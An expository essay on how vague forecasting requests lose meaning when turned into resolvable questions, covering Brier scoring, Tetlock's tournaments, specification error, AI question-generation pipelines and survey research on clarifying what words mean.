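# What is lost when vague requests become resolvable forecasting questions

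## Why forecasters need precise questions

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of estimating the probability of future events by weighing evidence, usually where no established statistical model gives the answer. Governments and companies commission such forecasts, and experts, crowds of volunteers and, increasingly, AI systems produce them. The principal, the person or body that asks for a forecast and will act on it, usually begins with a request in ordinary words. Forecasters work on a narrower, resolvable question, whose answer somebody can later settle by stated rules. Those rules (definitions, any threshold, a date, a source) are the question's resolution criteria. Operationalization means turning the request into one or more resolvable questions, and part of the request is nearly always lost in the process.

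Suppose a government department asks, "Is it getting riskier to rely on AI agents?" An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. The department's forecasters rewrite the request as a resolvable question: "Will a national government publicly confirm, between 1 January and 30 June 2027, that an AI agent accessed one of its systems without authorisation?" The two questions differ in at least six ways.

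| | The request | The resolvable question |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any harm that comes from relying on agents | Unauthorised access to a national government's systems |
| Severity | Presumably important, but unstated | Irrelevant: a peek at a canteen menu counts as much as the theft of a tax database |
| Trend | A comparison of now with earlier | One yes or no, with no earlier period beside it |
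| Date | None | 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Source | None | A government's public confirmation |
| Link to a decision | Implied: whether to go on using agents, and for what | None |

The date and the source are gains, because nobody could settle the question without them. Most of the other changes lose something, and the loss of the trend is the easiest to overlook. The question could resolve Yes in June 2027 even if the risk were falling, provided governments had confirmed four such intrusions in the half-year before. The question also drops the word "rely". An agent that breaks into a ministry may belong to a criminal gang, and its success is weak evidence about whether the department can trust the agents it uses itself.

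U is the target event, the outcome the principal cares about, and Q is the proxy, the event used to resolve the question. Here U is something like "serious harm by agents to the organizations that depend on them becomes more common", though nobody has yet asked the department whether it meant that. Q is a confirmed intrusion.

### What precision buys

The most tangible gain is a score. For yes-or-no questions the usual one is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

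B = (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) does this, so its baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing is 0.5.

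In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) describes forecasts of Scotland's referendum on independence. Before the vote, London bookmakers were offering close to even odds, while the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large research programme that Tetlock helped to lead, put secession at about 15%. Scotland voted to stay, so o = 0 and the 15% forecast scores (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225. A forecast of 45% would have scored 0.2025. Had Scotland left, the 15% forecast would have scored much worse, at 0.7225.

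The Brier score squares the error to encourage honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports f expects a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f = p, so reporting p gives the best expected score. Reputation can reward exaggeration instead. At the same seminar, the political scientist Robert Axelrod remarked that an analyst who says 100% and turns out right becomes the person everyone consults, while one who says 95% does not. If she believes 95%, saying 100% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0025, which is a mild deterrent. Some other scoring rules penalize a wrong 100% so severely that, as Tetlock put it, the forecaster never comes back.

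None of this arithmetic works on the word "might". Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the context. A forecaster who seems to have been wrong can also always say that the event almost happened or that it will happen yet. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock describes such defences from the aftermath of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When no weapons of mass destruction turned up, some supporters of the war replied that searchers would still find them, or that someone had smuggled them into Syria. Others said that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the right mistake to make. An adviser who tells the department that agents "may well become riskier" can use the same kinds of defence.

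Settled answers also give forecasters feedback and let researchers find out what improves a forecast. From 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a tournament among five research programmes. The intelligence community picked more than 200 questions, on subjects from the price of Brent crude oil to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project won, and it ran experiments while it competed, randomly assigning some forecasters to a course of about an hour on common biases and others to no course. Tetlock and colleagues credit the course with improving accuracy by about 10%. That improvement would have been hard to measure on questions whose answers stayed open to argument.

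Judging a forecaster takes many questions, because one outcome cannot show whether her 70% was sound. Of the many events she calls 70% likely, about 70% should happen. Passing this test is not enough, because a forecaster who only ever answers 60% or 40% can pass it while telling the person who requested the forecasts very little.

Developers can use the same records to train and test AI forecasters. A resolved question paired with its outcome is a labelled example. In training, a developer can reward the model according to the score its forecast earns. For testing, the developer can use questions that resolved after the model's training data ends. Both uses need many questions whose outcomes people can determine easily and without dispute, which rules out vague questions such as "Is it getting riskier?"

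### The clairvoyance test

Forecasters can use a thought experiment to check whether a question is precise enough. They imagine handing the question to a clairvoyant and ask whether she could tell them definitively if the resolution criteria came true. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, call this Tetlock's clairvoyance test.

Even a clairvoyant who could see every treaty, price and battle of the coming century couldn't answer "Will the US decline as a world power?" without asking what "decline" means. The guidelines suggest approaching the theme through several testable questions instead. Will the US lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual ranking of economies by GDP before 2050? Will the dollar lose its status as the leading reserve currency? Will US debt held by the public rise above 200% of GDP?

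These questions are much better, but the ones on the dollar and on debt have no date, which the same guidelines require elsewhere. Without a date, a clairvoyant could confirm a Yes but would have to look to the end of time to confirm a No. All three questions could also come out Yes or No without settling the original worry. For example, a more populous country might overtake the US in total GDP while American alliances, technology and military strength stayed where they were. The clairvoyance test checks whether events can settle the question, but not whether the question still matches what somebody wanted to know.

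The department's request fails the test for the same reason as the one about American decline. It doesn't specify the earlier period for comparison, who is at risk, or which harms count. Metaculus lists a similar question among its failures, "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", which fails because nobody has said how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. The resolvable version does far better, though a strict clairvoyant might want "authorisation" defined in the resolution criteria.

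### Rigor against relevance

At a 2015 seminar, Tetlock described a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Rigorous questions resolve unambiguously within a set time, while relevant ones address debates that policymakers care about, such as the stability of the eurozone or the intentions of Vladimir Putin. Tetlock said that these relevant questions cannot enter a forecasting tournament. The questions that can enter tend to be small, such as one about Spanish bond yields. Those yields have some bearing on the future of the eurozone, but anyone can dismiss it as "not much".

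When Karger and colleagues restated the trade-off seven years later, they emphasized delay. The most policy-relevant questions may take decades to resolve, and by then it may be too late to act on the answer. Delay is a separate obstacle from vagueness. Forecasters can define a catastrophe before 2070 precisely and still have no score until 2070, whereas "Is Russia becoming more aggressive?" concerns the present but lacks an agreed measure. If the harm the department has in mind builds slowly, even a precise version of its vague request will take a long time to resolve. Karger and colleagues recommend a portfolio that mixes rigorous questions of doubtful relevance with relevant ones that are hard to resolve, and they suggest grouping small indicators into clusters around a large outcome.

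Critics complain that the early tournaments hardly tried to balance ease of resolution against relevance. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that IARPA posed many questions in quick succession and optimized them for easy writing and easy resolution "at the expense of policy relevance". It recommends that the officials who will use the forecasts work with the people who write the questions. Tetlock had already made a similar point, using the image of a drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. He said researchers knew how to measure the accuracy of an answer but had much less to go on in measuring the quality of a question. Limited staff time also favors questions that are easy to resolve. Metaculus rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it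 judges them important enough.

Nassim Taleb, who writes on rare and extreme events, and his co-authors called the research on "superforecasters" (the tournament's top performers) a masquerade because it revealed nothing about extreme risks. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, the fullest defence of strict resolvability, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that the research was never meant to. The programme aimed to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required questions that resolve quickly and are neither too easy nor too hard. The organisers wanted events that expert question writers considered between 10% and 90% likely, since a question that everyone gets right, or that nobody can beat chance on, does not separate good forecasters from bad ones.

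They answer the charge that small events are trivial with an analogy. If vision scientists found a way to improve human eyesight by 30%, it would be odd to dismiss them because people still could not spot predators miles away. Sharper forecasts of minor naval clashes in the South China Sea might also draw attention to early signs of a major war. Better discrimination between events and non-events also reduces false alarms. On illustrative curves they base on tournament results, superforecasters who catch half of the real events raise false alarms on 16% of the non-events, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters.

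Their best argument, to my mind's eye of any official who has sat through a briefing, concerns trust.

Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if briefings on early warning signs had raised his probability of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10%, and whether he would have been more likely to act if the briefers could show him their track record. Forecasters need resolved questions to build a track record, and that record may not carry over to rare events such as pandemics. Tetlock and colleagues themselves expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and say that neither they nor their critics know how rare events must be before it disappears.

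The defence works when the purpose is to test forecasters. An examiner sets a question to find out who can answer it, and seldom needs the answer for anything else. A department that commissions a forecast wants the answer, and cares about the forecasters' ranking only as a reason to believe them. Questions that suit the examiner can therefore serve the department badly. For example, a filter that keeps only events between 10% and 90% likely will throw out the rare disaster, which may be what the department is worried about.

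Karger and colleagues mention the objection that the first tournaments were "games of trivial pursuits" and cite the 2017 edition of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* for a partial rebuttal. The rebuttal does seem only partial. They cite the same edition when they say that short-run forecasts help only if the events are real precursors of the larger outcome and point to something a policymaker could do about it. On that view, resolving cleanly is not enough to make a small question relevant.

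### Specification error

In survey research, a specification error arises when the concept being measured differs from the concept of interest, a definition that *When survey science met web tracking* takes from the statistician Paul Biemer. The article's example is a study of how long people spend on political news. The researchers must first list the web addresses that count as political news, and if the list includes pages that are not political, the total can be exact and still measure the wrong thing. Biemer, de Leeuw and colleagues (2017), in *Total Survey Error in Practice*, place specification error among the less commonly studied sources of error. They also warn that efforts to reduce one kind of error can increase another. Forecasting has a similar trade-off, since replacing "serious harm" with "publicly confirmed access" ends the argument over what is serious but moves Q further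 from U.

In forecasting terms, a specification error is a gap between Q and U. It is easy to confuse with inaccuracy and ambiguity, which are more familiar. Inaccuracy is a gap between the stated probability and what happens to Q, and better evidence or judgment can reduce it. Ambiguity means that people who agree on every fact still disagree on whether Q happened, and tighter wording can fix it. Neither remedy fixes a specification error, and tighter wording may make it worse.

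The Good Judgment Project once asked whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Tetlock recalls that some forecasters instead answered the question "Did Israel kill Arafat?", which hurt their accuracy. The better ones saw that polonium could have got there in several ways and leaned towards Yes. By Tetlock's account, the investigators did find evidence of it, so the question resolved in their favour. But someone who wanted to know who, if anyone, killed Arafat would have learned little from that result.

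The same thing could happen to the department. Suppose June 2027 passes without any government confirming an intrusion. The question resolves No, nobody disputes it, and every forecaster who gave a low probability earns an excellent Brier score. But over the same six months, agents at the department's contractors have been deleting records and paying false invoices, and one ministry has kept quiet about a break-in. This is a mismatch, because the official answer to the question differs from the answer the department would give to its own request. The specification error was there from the day somebody wrote the question, and would have been there even if the two answers had agreed. Scoring would not reveal the error, because the formula contains only f and o, and o records how Q resolved.

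## How AI systems write forecasting questions

Writing good forecasting questions by hand is slow, and the people who train and test AI forecasters need many of them. According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. Developers therefore also use AI systems to write the questions.

Chatbots working alone write forecasting questions badly. *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025) describes what four of them produced when Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's research programme, asked for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT repeatedly proposed questions about United Nations action, which Russia can veto. Gemini's questions required exact casualty counts and positions to the kilometre, which nobody publishes. Claude set a 50% threshold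 for sanctions without any way to measure them, and many of Grok's questions would have resolved only long after the fighting had ended. Developers of larger systems avoid such faults by giving the AI web access and having it write far more questions than they need, then using other AI agents to discard most of them.

### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI tools for research and forecasting. They publish the prompts (written instructions) for each AI agent, so readers can follow a question from start to finish.

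The agent starts with a seed, a piece of text that gives it a subject. In the autumn of 2025, the team used 2,500 seeds, of which 2,000 were news articles from around the world and 500 were explanations of long-term revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. Without seeds, the models tended to repeat themselves, choose topics too broad for a precise question, or write questions unconnected to current events.

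For each of 2,500 seeds, an agent with web search proposed up to seven drafts, producing 14,073 in total. Bosse and colleagues call these drafts proto-questions, meaning that their general intent is clear but their wording is too loose to resolve. In earlier experiments without web search, models made up sources and wrote questions such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025, when its operators had already moved it to 2026. Another agent then rewrote every draft as a full question, adding background, definitions, dates and a source for the answer. Each question had to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025.

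Four more agents, the verifiers, then checked the drafted questions. One judged whether a question was a worthwhile forecasting task, on which more research should produce a better forecast. Another judged whether informed readers would agree on the answer, and a third judged whether an AI agent could later look the answer up. A question needed the top mark from all three to pass. The fourth verifier made a forecast. The team had planned to discard questions with a forecast below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. After the team removed rejected questions and duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, or about one draft in nine.

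Bosse and colleagues justify this wasteful method by arguing that checking a question is much easier than writing a good one. That is plausible for ambiguity, since a careful reader can find an undefined term. But it is harder to check whether the question serves someone's purpose, because the finished question contains no record of that purpose.

### How well the questions resolve

In January 2026 the team had AI agents resolve the whole set. They returned 436 Yes answers, 1,058 No answers and 5 annulments, which are cancellations of questions that the criteria cannot settle. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 by hand and concluded that 3 of them needed annulling. If every annulment rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the check, the best estimate afterwards is

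(3 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 3.9%

with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, and the abstract of the paper presents the system as doing better than that. The evidence is weaker than the claim, because 8% lies inside the interval. The sample does make it unlikely that the machine-written questions are much worse. All three failures involved missing data. A US government shutdown halted the collection of one figure, and in the other two cases the permitted sources did not publish what the question needed.

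The estimate that the automatic resolutions are roughly 95% accurate comes from the same 100 questions. The expert found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that should have been annulled but weren't.

Bosse and colleagues also asked outside professional forecasters to rate 149 of the questions. The forecasters accepted 112, called 25 trivial or otherwise uninteresting, and rejected 12 as ambiguous or flawed. (The paper gives the number accepted as 122, but its total and its percentage, 75.2%, both imply 112.) The forecasters therefore did not accept about a quarter of the questions, even though AI verifiers had given them top scores.

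The set works well as a test for AI forecasters. A forecaster who gave every question a 29% chance of Yes, the overall rate, would get a Brier score of about 0.207. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model tested, scored 0.179, and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest, scored 0.134. On a sample of 500 questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when an agent broke each question into smaller ones and researched those as well.

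None of these measurements would detect a specification error. Annulment only identifies questions that nobody can settle, but a question about the wrong thing can still be settled from an excellent source. The forecasters' ratings come closer because they include a category for uninteresting questions, but a forecaster can find a question interesting without knowing whether it matches what the requester wanted to know.

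### The draft and the finished question

A draft is most likely to lose its meaning in the rewriting step. In the prompt for this step, Bosse and colleagues tell the agent that faithfulness to the original question is "desirable", but that they will judge its work first on quality. By quality they mean, among other things, that every term is defined, a source will exist by 31 December, and a person could find the answer in about ten minutes. They also want the outcome to be uncertain, ideally with a reasonable forecast between 30% and 70%, and the agent should be willing to change numerical thresholds to achieve this.

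That permission can change a question's purpose. Suppose the department in the earlier example would switch its agents off if intrusions reached 50 a year, but forecasters expect about 10. They would put the probability of reaching 50 near zero, so an agent following the prompt would lower the threshold to about 10. The department would then learn whether the year had been slightly worse than expected, but none of its plans depend on that.

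Bosse and colleagues also recommend looking for a *pars pro toto*, a part that can stand for the whole. In their example, the agent could replace a question about war between China and Taiwan before 2027 with one about whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. "Missile" is easier to define than "war", but a blockade could grow into a war with few missiles at first, and one night's exchange could exceed ten missiles without leading to war. The example also moves the deadline from 2027 to 2025 without comment. They advise asking whether the US drug regulator will approve a particular drug rather than how many new drugs it will approve. A reader would learn much more about the regulator's overall behavior from the count than from the single approval.

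No later step compares the finished question with the draft. The verifiers' prompts cover only the title, background and criteria. The ambiguity checklist does include technicalities that could make a question resolve against its "spirit", but a verifier has to infer that spirit from the finished wording. The agent that resolves the question must be extremely literal and let the criteria override any reasonable interpretation. Only the agent that rewrites the draft is told to stay faithful to it, and its instructions rank faithfulness second.

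This is a sensible design for testing forecasters. An AI agent drafts the questions from a news story rather than from a principal's request, so nobody loses an answer they needed if the rewritten version is about something else. Bosse and colleagues treat unambiguous resolution as a primary quality and decision-relevance as a secondary one because, as they rightly argue, usefulness depends on who is deciding and in what context. They do want their questions to be "consequential", but they define that by the skills a question exercises and check it by looking at the range of topics. The design becomes a problem when someone starts such a system with a principal's request and leaves the rest unchanged.

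### News articles and research papers as starting points

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to write training questions for AI forecasters from news articles about past events, since waiting for new events would have been too slow. A model reads an article and writes up to three questions that it answers, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The answer is usually a name or a place, copied word for word from the article. A forecasting model whose training data ends before the event can then try to predict it.

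Chandak and colleagues used a model to generate 744,963 questions from 248,321 articles. A second model kept the 295,274 in which the question and answer were based entirely on the article, the question was about the future, and the answer was definite and available by the publication date. Picking the best question from each article reduced the number to 157,260, and removing questions that gave away their own answers reduced it to 150,500. They then dropped every question with a numerical answer, more than half of the remainder, and a date limit brought the final collection, OpenForesight, to 52,183. A model trained on 10,000 filtered questions beat one trained on 30,000 that had been screened only for giveaway answers.

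OpenForesight checks its questions against the source, which Bosse and colleagues do not, but it checks only facts. When several questions from one article pass, the model gives priority to those with clear answers and "high relevance", though there is no user to whom they could be relevant. The method also can't serve a principal directly, because it needs an article that already contains the answer. It would affect a principal only through the forecasters it trains, which would be trained on "who" and "where" questions and hardly at all on "how many" or "how much worse".

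*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) aims to turn research into forecasts that could inform policy, which is closer to a principal's aim. The system, built on FutureSearch's tools, divides a paper into chunks and has an agent extract claims that events could prove wrong. It proposes ten questions per chunk and keeps the best two. Later stages check the questions for ambiguity and for a public source, and one agent looks for loopholes while another acts as a hostile peer reviewer.

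Hillebrandt gives decision-relevance an explicit weight. Agents score each question from 0 to 100 on six qualities, and the system combines them:

priority = 0.25·I + 0.25·N + 0.20·T + 0.10·(soon + sudden + sharp)

The I score measures importance, defined as whether knowing the answer would change policy or spending. N measures neglectedness, or how little others have studied the question, and T measures tractability, or how feasible a meaningful forecast is. The other three scores are higher if the question resolves soon, if the outcome is a sudden event, and if it could come without warning. Hillebrandt takes these three from the philosopher Toby Ord, who used them to pick out risks that deserve urgent attention. Ord's "soon" criterion becomes a preference for early resolution when applied to questions.

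The preference can determine which questions pass the cut-off, which is 60. Take two questions that both score 70 on importance, neglectedness and tractability, which gives each 49 points. One is about a sudden break-in by an AI agent and scores 80, 90 and 70 on the last three qualities, for a total of 73. The other is about agents slowly corrupting public records and scores 20, 10 and 10, for a total of 53. The second question is rejected although it is as important as the first. It would need an importance score of 98 to pass.

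Relevance is also considered late in the process. In the largest of Hillebrandt's trials, on AI agents and cybersecurity, the first filter cut 75 questions to 15 based only on uncertainty, available data and difficulty. Agents then scored the importance of only those 15, and 3 questions remained at the end. Most deadlines fall in late 2027, so there are no results yet on how well the questions resolve. Hillebrandt keeps the rejected drafts and their quality scores in the final report, so readers can check whether they would have preferred one of those.

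| | Bosse and colleagues | Chandak and colleagues | Hillebrandt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Testing AI forecasters | Training AI forecasters | Forecasts to inform policy |
| Source of topics | News and company revenue forecasts | News articles that contain the answer | Research papers and similar texts |
| Main checks | Forecasting quality, ambiguity, resolvability | Support in the article, definite answer, no giveaways, no numbers | Uncertainty, data, priority, ambiguity, hostile review |
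| Decision-relevance | Secondary | A vague preference among valid questions | A quarter of the priority score |
| Comparison with the starting text | None after rewriting | The answer must match the article | None described after the first draft |

### What the filters favour

Each check is reasonable by itself, but together they favour certain kinds of question, most clearly those with short horizons. Bosse and colleagues allowed eleven weeks for events to happen. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (October 2026) describes a system with a horizon of 24 hours. Developers who want scores quickly need short horizons, but these also affect what the questions are about. FutureSearch's 500 company seeds concerned revenue in 2030 and 2035, but every question written from them had to resolve by the end of 2025, and none of the twelve topics in the final set is company revenue. The published examples that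 involve companies are mostly about an institution's decision, such as whether the US drug regulator will approve an eye treatment from Aldeyra Therapeutics.

Published data have a similar advantage. A question passes only if a source will exist on the resolution date and an AI agent can read it. Bosse and colleagues found that most agents struggle with web pages that require filling in a form or clicking to load more, and with finding specific values in long PDFs. They therefore tell the resolvability verifier that if it can't open a source today, a later agent probably won't be able to either. This favours data on ordinary web pages. For the department, it would rule out a ministry's internal incident log, which is probably the best record of what the ministry's agents have done wrong.

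Official acts pass nearly every check because they have a date, an author and a public document. In the final set, 676 of the 1,499 questions (45%) fall under three topics: regulatory and policy actions (337), US government and public policy (189), and court cases and investigations (150). Even questions about the physical world can become questions about statements. For example, international inspectors had lost track of Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, and one question was whether the International Atomic Energy Agency would explicitly state that it had restored its "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors could recover most of that knowledge without the agency saying so publicly by December.

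The topic table covers only the questions that passed the filters, so it can't show how much of this pattern comes from the filters and how much from the seeds. News is full of official acts, and Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that their seeds favour current affairs over science and technology. Chandak and colleagues also list reliance on news as a source of bias.

Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, the answer was almost always No, because governments and bodies such as the EU are slow. A principal who asks whether the EU will carry out a policy, and hears that the question resolved No, may conclude that the policy has failed when it is only late. The pattern also casts doubt on the filter for uncertainty. The verifiers gave these questions the top mark, which was meant for questions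 that could easily go either way, but the outcomes were quite predictable to anyone who knew how institutions work.

A resolvable question may also be uninformative. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) gave eight models 293 target questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. For each target, a model had to write a smaller question that would resolve within a 30-day window and shed light on the larger one. The researchers then measured how far the target's market price moved when the smaller question resolved. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest commercial model in the test, wrote resolvable questions 94% of the time, slightly more often than the much newer GPT-5.4 at 91%. But price movements around GPT-3.5 Turbo's questions showed no statistically reliable increase over movements at random moments. For GPT-5.4 and two other leading models,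 the movements were reliably larger than at random moments, but by a small margin. The measure is noisy because prices also move for unrelated reasons, but scores rose steeply with the models' general ability, which suggests that later models will do better. Resolvability showed no such trend, so a developer who filters for it alone could miss the improvement entirely.

### Systems that start from a request

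A few newer tools start with what a user wants to know. The simplest way to preserve the user's meaning is to keep their wording, and FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* recommends passing the user's criteria to the forecasting system word for word. This prevents the AI from changing the question, but it doesn't close any gap between what users mean and what they write. In Radiant, where users arrange forecasts on a visual map, AI helps them formulate the questions and find connections they may have missed, according to *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers*.

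FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* starts from a choice the user has to make. In its opening example, a policymaker is deciding whether to back a legal pause on training the most advanced AI models in the US. Claude Opus 5 put the chance of an AI disaster causing over a billion dollars in damage at 62% if the pause became law and 8% if it did not. The model reasoned that Congress would pass such a law only after a severe shock, so a world with a pause is probably already in trouble. The forecasts may well have been sound, but they described what usually accompanies a pause, when the policymaker wanted to know what a pause would do. Someone who read them hastily could wrongly conclude that pauses cause disasters.

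FutureSearch's remedy is to have the user supply the options and context, and to tell the forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide. It restricts the method to cases with a single decision-maker, full context, and a choice that comes soon and is hard to reverse. Grantmaking fits well, since a funder might enter no funding, partial funding and full funding, and receive a forecast of the outcome under each. This restores the link to a decision, which most resolvable questions lose. But the outcome still needs its own question, and the app helps write one about the applicant's goal, which may differ from the funder's. For example, an applicant might hope to train 200 teachers, while the funder wants children to read better.

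*Design sketches* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, contains the most complete plan for handling a vague request, though it is only a sketch. It describes a tool that would take a question such as "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" and explore several ways of making it precise. The tool would choose a few, perhaps after consulting the user, forecast each one and report the results in terms that suit that user, explaining how the answers might differ from what the user had in mind. Forethought also suggests building a separate tool to search for all the ways a precise question could miss what the user intended, and collecting examples of ordinary questions paired with precise ones that help answer them. Developers could use either to test how faithful a precise question is to the original request. Both depend on knowing what the user intended, most of which is left unstated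 in a request as short as the one about UK AI.

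## Finding out what the person asking means

Checking a precise question against a principal's intention requires knowing what that intention is. The obvious way to find out is to ask, and survey researchers have measured how much asking helps. In their experiments, people often misunderstood words as ordinary as "furniture", "bedroom" and "job".

### Interviews with known right answers

US government surveys include questions such as whether someone has bought household furniture. The agency behind the question has an official definition of furniture that excludes lamps, but in a strictly standardized interview, the interviewer isn't allowed to say so. If a respondent asks whether a lamp counts, the interviewer repeats the question or replies "whatever it means to you", so that everyone hears the same words and no interviewer influences the answers.

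Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, tested whether people understand the same words in the same way. In telephone interviews, 109 people answered twelve government survey questions about fictional characters, using floor plans, job descriptions and shopping receipts that the interviewers never saw. The researchers had built these scenarios from the official definitions, so they knew the right answer to every question. Half the scenarios were straightforward, such as a receipt for an end table, and half were complicated, such as a receipt for a floor lamp.

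The 55 interviewers, all Census Bureau professionals, each followed one of five procedures. In straightforward cases, almost every answer was right under all five. The results for complicated cases were very different, according to the accuracy figures in Conrad and Schober's (2005) review of this research, *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*.

| When the interviewer could clarify | How | Right answers in complicated cases | Median interview, minutes |
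|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 28% | 3.4 |
| Only on request | Reading the official definition | 59% | 7.8 |
| Only on request | In the interviewer's own words | 55% | 7.4 |
| On request or unasked | Reading the official definition | 66% | 7.6 |
| On request or unasked | In the interviewer's own words | 87% | 11.5 |

Each extra minute raised accuracy by about seven percentage points. Tripling the length of every interview is a serious expense for an agency that interviews thousands of households. But a forecasting team usually has one principal, and eight more minutes of that person's time is very little compared with months of forecasts about the wrong thing.

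The clarification has to address the actual difficulty. In 46 complicated cases, interviewers gave accurate but irrelevant parts of a definition, and only 15 answers were right, hardly better than with no help.

Misunderstandings are hard to notice because both sides agree on the straightforward cases. The government department that wants to know whether relying on AI agents is getting riskier would surely agree with its forecasters that an agent wiping a tax database is serious harm. After a few examples like that, both sides could easily believe they meant the same thing by "riskier".

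Complicated cases might be rarer in real life than in a laboratory study where they made up half of the total. Conrad and Schober (2000) therefore had interviewers call 227 people at home for *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*. The interviewers asked each person the same ten questions about housing and purchases twice, about a week apart. The first interview was always standardized. The second was standardized for a random half of the respondents and conversational for the rest, which meant interviewers could explain the questions however they liked. When both interviews were standardized, 11% of answers changed, which is about the normal rate of slips and lapses of memory, compared with 22% when the second was conversational. One respondent reported five people living in the home, then four after learning that a family member away at college did not count.

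This time the researchers did not know the correct answers, so they could not assume that a changed answer was a better one. But they also asked people to list their purchases. In the standardized interviews, 57% of the listed purchases fitted the official definitions, compared with 95% in the conversational interviews, which took 9 minutes instead of 5.

Better wording could have prevented some of the errors with less effort. When people misunderstood "expenses for moving", they nearly always got one of two points wrong, one of which was whether hiring a truck and doing the work themselves counted. An extra phrase would have prevented most of those errors. With "household furniture", people went wrong on 23 of the definition's 26 parts, and a question that spelled out all 23 would be unreadable.

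### Why waiting to be asked fails

In the laboratory experiment, respondents who could get a definition by asking did so in only 47% of the complicated cases. In a sample of the conversational interviews, which respondents did at home, they asked for clarification on only 6 of 165 questions, although the interviewers had encouraged them to speak up if they had the slightest doubt.

Asking a stranger what "bedroom" means takes some effort and perhaps some nerve, so Conrad and Schober put the same questions on a computer, where clicking a word showed its definition. When told only that definitions were available, people clicked in 23% of complicated cases, less often than people had asked by telephone. When told to look up definitions to be sure they had understood, they clicked in 83%. The main obstacle therefore seems to be that people do not suspect that an ordinary word has an unusual meaning.

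Giving respondents part of a definition can make them suspicious enough to ask for the rest. In another experiment from the 2005 review, the researchers asked how many people live in a house and added a part of the definition that was irrelevant to the respondent's case, such as that live-in servants count. Requests for the full definition rose from 25% to 43%. When the added part did settle the respondent's case, the rate was 21%.

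People also ask for clarification more often when a misunderstanding would hurt them. Participants who had to count bedrooms to look up a rent asked for definitions in 48% of complicated cases, compared with 23% for participants who were only answering a survey. Forecasters resemble the second group, since misreading the request does not hurt their scores.

### Misaligned concepts and borderline cases

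*Everyday Concepts and Classification Errors* (Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two problems that can produce the same wrong answer. The first is misaligned concepts, where two people unknowingly use one word in different senses. The second is borderline cases, which fit a concept poorly, so people hesitate even if they share a definition.

In their larger experiment, 2,722 people completed a web survey in which each judged twelve short descriptions, either of living arrangements or of people with health conditions. Some received a definition close to the everyday sense of "residence" or "disability", others received a technical one, and a control group received none. The technical definition of disability, for example, depended mostly on whether someone receives payments because they cannot work. People given the everyday definition of disability classified 83% of the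 descriptions correctly, compared with 59% for those given the technical one. The second group had read the definition and could reopen it with a click, but they kept judging by what "disability" normally meant to them. Only about one person in five ever reopened a definition. Renaming the concept "designated impairment" made people more than twice as likely to look at the definition, but most still relied on the everyday sense.

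Borderline cases caused errors even when no concepts clashed. Using the everyday definition of residence, people judged 85% of the clear cases correctly and 60% of the borderline ones.

The department could run into both problems. Its officials may use "AI agents" to mean the products they have bought, while the forecasters count any program that acts on its own, including one run by a criminal gang. The way to fix this misalignment is to state the definition and then try it on examples, because people may read a definition and keep using the term as they did before. But even if both sides mean the purchased products, a clerk might approve a false invoice that one of those agents drafted. Whether the agent caused the loss is a borderline case that the department's existing definitions won't settle, so someone there has to decide.

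### Where the comparison with surveys breaks down

The person asking for a forecast is like a survey's sponsor, who chose the words, and the forecaster is like the respondent, who has to work out what they mean. In both cases, people use the same ordinary words to mean different things without noticing, easy examples make them think they agree when they don't, and someone who has misunderstood rarely thinks to ask.

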